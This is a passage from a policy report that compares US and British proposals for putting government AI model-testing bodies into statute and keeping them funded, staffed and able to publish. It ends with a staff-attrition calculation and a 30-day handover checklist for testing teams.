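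A second proposal is closer to the institute's needs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. A legal right of access would protect the institute if a company changed its mind about providing it. It might not have helped in September, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee acknowledges, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer given conflicting instructions by the British and American governments might release the model in Britain later.

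Ministers have not committed to either proposal. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

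## 2026: Proposals to protect public AI evaluation, tested against past cases

The US Congress has been trying since 2024 to give its government's AI testers a basis in statute, and it is closer to doing so than the British Parliament. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a House bill in 2024 to codify the AI Safety Institute and in February 2025 promised another, according to Baksh (2025) in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*. The House science committee unanimously approved the latest version on 25 June 2026. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the full House, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Party opposition probably doesn't explain the delay to this bill, since AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five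 Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. Any of the 11 bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### The bills in Congress

The committee's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep the centre in NIST and leave testing voluntary. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also published a much larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would require independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that increase with the developer's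 size.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, but they differ on who would do the testing, and therefore on how much expertise the government would keep. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would start a testing programme in the Energy Department, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company.

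The last column of the table is an inference from each bill's design.

| Bill | Who would test | What it would secure | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre | A legal basis for five years | Companies' cooperation, publication, staff |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The centre, and private auditors it licenses | A larger authorised budget, and compulsory audits of large developers | The team, during a move out of NIST |
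| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block models | The government's own testing skills |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any release | The government's own testing skills |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Direct access, and binding standards | The present team, until most of the Act takes effect |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | An Energy Department programme | Compulsory evaluation before deployment | The existing team in Commerce |

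The SAFE AI Act would do the most for public expertise, because government staff would do the testing and see models before companies used them, even internally. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and its sponsors are still asking for comments on an outline, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The centre would have to keep its testers until then.

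### Putting the centre into statute

No law makes the centre independent, although PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing it by memo, and Transformer suggests that the stability might attract more talent. But a statute would protect the centre's authority much better than its staff. The cybersecurity agency CISA has a statute and is still open, but it has lost almost a third of its workforce since January 2025. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also has a statute, but it has no staff.

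The June bill has gaps that would be easy to close. It requires the commerce secretary to "establish" a centre but does not transfer the existing centre's staff, files or agreements. The secretary would presumably just rename the existing centre, but one who disliked its testers could set up a new one instead. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it transferred staff and records and kept existing contracts in force.

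The bill also lets the secretary appoint the director without setting a term or restricting dismissal, so another director could last only four days. The centre's legal basis would expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorises funding through fiscal 2032. If the bill became law in early 2027, the centre would expire a few months into fiscal 2032.

The June draft would give the centre its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the entry it would add to the parent law's table of contents mistakenly still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". A president could not easily change a name fixed in law, and September's "super intelligence" order covers only non-statutory documents. However, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60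 days to propose a statutory definition. Congress may therefore have to decide whether to adopt the new vocabulary.

### A budget of its own

Congress usually authorises an amount first, then provides the money through a separate appropriation. The June bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, but would not appropriate the money. Congress authorised funding for the Administrative Conference of the United States twice, in 2004 and 2008, before giving it any money to reopen.

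Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. According to Transformer, a procedural rule keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for the centre. The larger June draft would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. That is more than the British institute's estimated budget.

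A separate budget line would make cuts visible and stop NIST from quietly spending the centre's money elsewhere. It would also make the centre easier to defund, as it did with OTA. Money that stays available for several years would help more, because the centre could sign longer contracts for computing and keep paying staff through a budget dispute. None of the proposals clearly provides multi-year money.

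A full budget does not guarantee that staff keep their jobs, as the layoff notices to mine safety researchers showed in 2025. Congress later protected those jobs in a spending act. A similar clause for the centre could require a minimum number of working evaluators, which would be harder to evade than a required level of funding.

### Which department should host it

According to Transformer, members of the science committee have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State because Commerce's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy is the strongest candidate because it employs weapons scientists, runs secure laboratories and owns supercomputers. But it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the centre there could recreate the conflict that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Department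 of War would be a large customer for the models being tested, and would probably keep more of the results secret.

Technical teams can survive their agency's closure if other agencies are willing to take them in, as the Bureau of Mines' safety laboratories did. President Nixon's transfer of science advice to the National Science Foundation went badly because the foundation received the duties but few of the people.

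Even a move within Commerce would carry that risk. The larger June draft would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the department. Under the layoff rules in force since September, staff have no right to follow their work when it moves within a single agency, and a move between two parts of one department would probably count as such a move. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that gives them that right. The committee's bill only says that the secretary "may" study a move, so the secretary might never even compare the options.

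For now, the committee's bill looks better than a transfer because it would give the director some influence without moving anybody. White House officials would have to include the director in any interagency process they convene on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This year officials decided on export controls for Anthropic's models with little regard for the centre's tests. Under the bill, they could still reject the centre's advice, but they could no longer leave the centre out of the discussion.

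### Publishing the results

Under the June bill, the director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This would give the centre a legal basis for publishing but would not have prevented this year's halt, because a director under pressure from the White House could decide that publication was inappropriate. The bill also forbids the centre to release information a developer has provided unless the developer consents. It does not make clear whether a score counts as the developer's information if the centre obtained it by testing a model the developer supplied. Congress should settle this in the bill before a developer disputes it.

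A stronger rule would require the centre to publish its main findings on a model within, for example, 60 days of the model's release. The centre could withhold only details that would help someone carry out an attack. It would have to announce how many reports it had withheld, send the full versions to congressional committees and review each decision to withhold after a year. Senator Ted Budd's request that the centre publish "to the extent possible" would leave much more to officials' discretion.

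The British government never published the alarming results of the Building Research Establishment's 2001 cladding test and then forgot them, which supports a duty to publish. But the same laboratory had published its 1994 tests, and officials still left the guidance unchanged. A duty to publish therefore works better if somebody also has to reply. For example, the commerce secretary could be required to answer any finding of serious danger in writing.

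While access is voluntary, a duty to publish may lead developers that expect embarrassing reports to stop sharing models. Congress could solve this by making access mandatory too, or by limiting the duty to models already on sale, which the centre can test without the developer's help.

### Access that outlasts the office

Under the June bill, developers would sign voluntary agreements with the centre's director. If the centre expired or moved, those agreements could lose one of their parties. The agreements would be safer if companies signed with the United States, acting through the commerce secretary "or any successor", and if the text explicitly covered renaming and transfer. This change needs no legislation, so the department could make it when it next renegotiates.

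Compulsory access is stronger. The 1974 Act gave nuclear regulators a right to information and physical access at other agencies' facilities, and the SAFE AI Act would give evaluators similar rights inside companies. Under the original FRONTIER Act, developers would instead give access to private auditors, who would report to the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Government staff would then read about a model's behaviour more often than they observed it.

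A legal right to test AI models is of little use to an agency without the staff to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a proposed testing requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Even if a company submitted every model on time, CAISI could have no staff free to test them.

The June bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using what a developer shares with the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. This should encourage companies to be frank. But if Congress later made the centre a regulator, it might have to ignore the best evidence its own staff had collected. An exception for serious and immediate danger would keep most of the benefit.

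### Open methods and a second archive

Releasing software as open source is the cheapest way to protect methods. Anybody can keep a copy of Inspect, the British institute's testing software, as volunteers did with 18F's guides. But in Harry Collins's study, no one managed to build the new laser from written sources alone. Outsiders would also lack the private test problems, which the centre cannot publish without spoiling them.

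A second body needs to keep an archive of those private problems. OTA's reports are still easy to find because its staff gave copies to libraries and universities when the office was closing. An Energy Department laboratory could hold the centre's classified material, and another part of NIST could hold the rest. The June bill would also let the centre share information with similar institutes in friendly countries, so Britain could keep copies of some unclassified tests. It could not keep copies of anything a developer had supplied in confidence.

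The second body should also rerun a few old evaluations every year to check that it gets the same scores. Someone also has to read the findings, and sending the department's leaders an annual list of unresolved warnings would cost almost nothing.

### Visiting and fixed-term staff

The June bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. It would also allow staff exchanges with allied institutes and require an annual report on skills the centre lacks. Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15 but withdrew that amendment as well.

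These arrangements bring in people who would never choose a government career. They also create a group of former colleagues who understand the work, like the professors and officials who helped revive the Administrative Conference. But a fixed-term employee leaves on a known date and takes recent knowledge with them, and an expert on loan may have to judge a future employer. The main official in charge of Britain's fire safety guidance had earlier spent nine years splitting his time between the government and the laboratory that advised it.

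Managers can reduce the first problem by staggering the terms. If twelve people start two-year terms together, they will all leave together. If one starts every two months instead, each newcomer will have 11 others to learn from. Solving the second problem requires rules on which companies a visitor may test, and perhaps a delay before the visitor can join one of them.

### Testers outside the centre

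The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills depend on independent organisations to test models. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI policy group Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that he wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because he thinks fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Demand for such firms is about to grow anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

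Other testers would preserve some expertise if the government closed the centre. They might also notice what the centre had missed, as private scientists did in two British murder cases. But when Britain handed council audits to private firms, the firms trained too few new auditors, and the system collapsed several years later. Commercial auditors could also hire away some of the centre's already small staff.

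A tester that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the simpler possibility that, with only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

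The best arrangement is probably a capable public team with private testers working alongside it. The public team could check some private results by repeating the tests, and its staff would know enough to recognise a poor report. Relying entirely on outsiders would repeat the British building department's mistake of keeping almost nobody who could interpret a contractor's findings.

### The case against protection

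Some of these safeguards could make the centre worse. A statute that lists particular tests, for example, can tie an office to questions that stop mattering, and AI changes every few months. The June bill sensibly reduces this risk by leaving the definition of a "covered frontier system" to officials, who would publish it within 180 days and could then update it.

The White House also opposes another regulator, and in spring 2026 it told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the larger June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than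 good because it would override so many state laws. That objection does not apply to a bill that only codifies the centre, which is a good reason for Congress to pass the smaller measure separately.

Duplication is a fair complaint if two offices run the same test for the same reader. The June bill tells the director to avoid unnecessary overlap with NIST's existing AI work. Congress should be careful about extending that rule to other agencies. Duplication was the main argument for closing OTA, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not publish its first technology assessment until seven years after the closure.

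The most serious worry is that protection will preserve a bad office. Public ownership did not stop the Building Research Establishment from misunderstanding fire ratings, and the Environmental Protection Agency took 14 years to finish assessing formaldehyde. If the centre began to miss dangerous capabilities, a government would need to be able to replace its leaders quickly. But weak protection doesn't ensure that bad offices close. British executive agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

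The June bill would close the centre after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. This would force a review, but American agencies have been most likely to end at about that age, and Congress could let the centre expire simply because it was busy. A better version would have GAO assess the centre's work a year before the deadline. If Congress did not renew the centre, its files, agreements and staff would pass to a named successor, so lawmakers could close a poor office without destroying its expertise.

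### Losing ten people out of thirty

None of the bills can stop people from resigning, so a testing office also needs to survive departures. Imagine a team of 30 with ten specialisms, such as biology testing or running simulated networks. Two people can do each one, and the other ten staff do general work. If ten of the 30 leave at random, the chance that a particular specialism loses both its holders is

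10/30 × 9/29 ≈ 0.10

With ten specialisms, the team should expect to lose about one. If only one person could do each, it would expect to lose 10 × 10/30, or about 3.3. Training a second person for each specialism prevents more than two-thirds of the expected loss. Even so, the team has about a 73 percent chance of losing at least one specialism completely.

On average, between four and five of the surviving specialisms would have only one holder left, because the chance of losing exactly one of a pair is 2 × (10 × 20)/(30 × 29), or about 0.46. The team would look mostly intact, but the next resignation could eliminate one of these specialisms.

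People rarely leave at random. Specialists get more outside offers than generalists, and two people with the same skill attract the same employers, often work for the same manager and may resign over the same decision. Let q be the chance that the second holder leaves, given that the first has left. The expected loss is then

10 × 1/3 × q

If departures are random, q is 9/29. If q rises to 0.6, the team loses two specialisms on average. If the holders of a specialism always leave together, q is 1 and the team loses 3.3 on average, the same as if nobody had trained a second person.

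| Which ten people leave | Specialisms lost |
|---|---|
| Random, two holders each | 1.0 on average |
| Random, but only from the 20 specialists | 2.4 on average |
| Five complete pairs | 5 |
| One person from each pair | 0 |

If both people with a skill are new hires, a dismissal of probationary staff can remove them together. A manager can make this less likely by pairing a new hire with a long-serving colleague, ideally one who reports to a different manager. The second person only needs to be able to run the test and recognise a strange result. The June bill's 15 specially paid experts would not be enough to cover ten specialisms twice, so the team would also have to train some of its ordinary staff.

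### A handover list for the first 30 days

Going by the calculation, the specialisms with only one expert left should come first. After a closure, merger or wave of resignations, the remaining manager should take these steps, in roughly this order.

- **Days 1 to 3:** Keep departing staff's accounts open so that they can hand over their work, as 18F's staff could not. List who can still perform each specialism alone, and mark those with one person or nobody.
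- **Days 3 to 10:** Have each departing specialist watch a successor run a complete test. Watching shows the specialist which steps the written instructions leave out.
- **Days 3 to 10:** Introduce successors to the people at developers and other agencies who actually answer calls. Check whose name is on each agreement and when it ends.
- **Days 10 to 20:** Rerun at least one old evaluation from the files, with nobody helping. If the scores don't match, ask the person who ran it while that person is still easy to reach.
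- **Days 10 to 20:** Write down every unpublished warning, every test the team abandoned and why. Give each warning to a named person who must follow it up.
- **Days 20 to 30:** Copy the records, software, test problems and account details to the second archive, and have someone there open them.
- **Days 20 to 30:** Ask former staff whether successors may call them, and arrange any contracts or security clearances this requires.

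If there is time for only one of these, the supervised test run should come first for any skill that only one person has, because that person may be gone in a month, while the files will probably still be there.
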